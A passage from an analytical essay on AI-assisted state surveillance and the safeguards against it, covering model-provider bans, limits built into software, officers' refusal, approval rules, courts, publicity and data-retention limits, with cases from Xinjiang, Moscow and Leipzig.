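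OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly use several companies' models. Its February 2026 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes another user whose tactics targeted dissidents and critics around the world. A ban by one company can make such work slower and more expensive, and publishing the case can warn the targets, but a ban can't prevent the work while good alternatives are available. The company also has to notice the misuse, and an operator who asks only for help with ordinary code may reveal little about the code's purpose.

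Developers who sell a complete system have more control than those who sell access to a model. Sania and colleagues urge them to assume that governments will find new uses for their products, and to build limits into the software instead of relying on users to follow a policy. For example, a plate reader could block searches that lack a valid case number. A determined government could still demand a version without the limit, or build its own.

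### Officers who can refuse

*Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* argues that some penalties need people to carry them out, and that those people can refuse. The most hopeful historical examples are large confrontations. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled police and soldiers, but local commanders held them back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

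Refusal by officers is a poor way to correct individual errors. If officers ignored one flag in ten at random, about 10,000 people would escape punishment, but the share of remaining flags that were correct would still be just under 1%. An officer who knows the schoolteacher personally might spare her, but one who doesn't would have no reason to doubt the flag. Refusal matters more as a limit on how many people are punished, because a ruler who suspects that the police will not arrest 100,000 people may not give the order.

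Officers usually obey, as most did in Moscow's metro and in Xinjiang. Software can also make quiet disobedience harder. Human Rights Watch found that the Xinjiang app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks, so an official who skips assigned visits may have to explain why. Giving officers more discretion would let them spare people, but it could also let them harass people the software did not flag.

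Automation weakens the safeguard further by removing the officer. Russia, for example, automatically bars men called up for military service from leaving the country. Someone still has to write and maintain the software, but a government can find a few willing engineers more easily than thousands of willing policemen.

One reason to require an official's approval for a penalty, instead of only letting the official cancel it, is that an official who objects can protect someone by leaving the file unsigned. If the penalty takes effect unless cancelled, the official has to act openly, which takes more courage and leaves a record. Requiring a named person to approve each penalty would also show who was responsible, though it would do little if that person approved everything.

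### When the state wants dissent punished

All these safeguards work differently if a government treats lawful dissent as an offence. Better review would still help people like the teacher, who oppose the banned slogan or have nothing to do with it. In the country of 10 million, one good review would spare about 90,000 innocent people. It would also leave 941 organisers to be punished. If their movement was peaceful, the review would have helped the state persecute them more precisely.

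A government can also keep a safeguard in name only. Sania and colleagues call these "symbolic safeguards" and argue that they make a system look legitimate without restraining it. In Xinjiang, officials reviewed the flags but rejected fewer than 2% of them. An internal audit there could have reported that nearly every flag was correct, because the party decided what counted as suspicious.

Safeguards controlled by someone outside the agency have a better chance of working. Williams's lawyers can return to court if Detroit breaks its agreement, and the police chief cannot cancel the judge's authority. A national government has more ways to avoid court control. Russia ignored the European Court's ruling for Glukhin, and its own courts rejected most challenges to metro detentions. Judges can restrain a government only while it obeys them, and it is most likely to obey when voters, officials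 and other institutions would resist or punish disobedience.

Publicity sometimes works even without independent courts, as it did over Zhengzhou's red health codes. But the depositors there had advantages that most dissidents lack, because many people shared their grievance and the national government could blame local officials. Embarrassing the national government into withdrawing its own policy would have been much harder.

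Limits on data collection can outlast the government that made them, because a later government cannot search records that do not exist. If a city never stores where people travelled, its new rulers cannot use last year's journeys to find everyone who attended a rally. They could start collecting immediately, but people would have some chance to notice and adapt. Deleting face templates is not enough if the police keep the ordinary video, because a government that seized the footage could run every face through the software again. British Transport Police keeps such video for 31 days.
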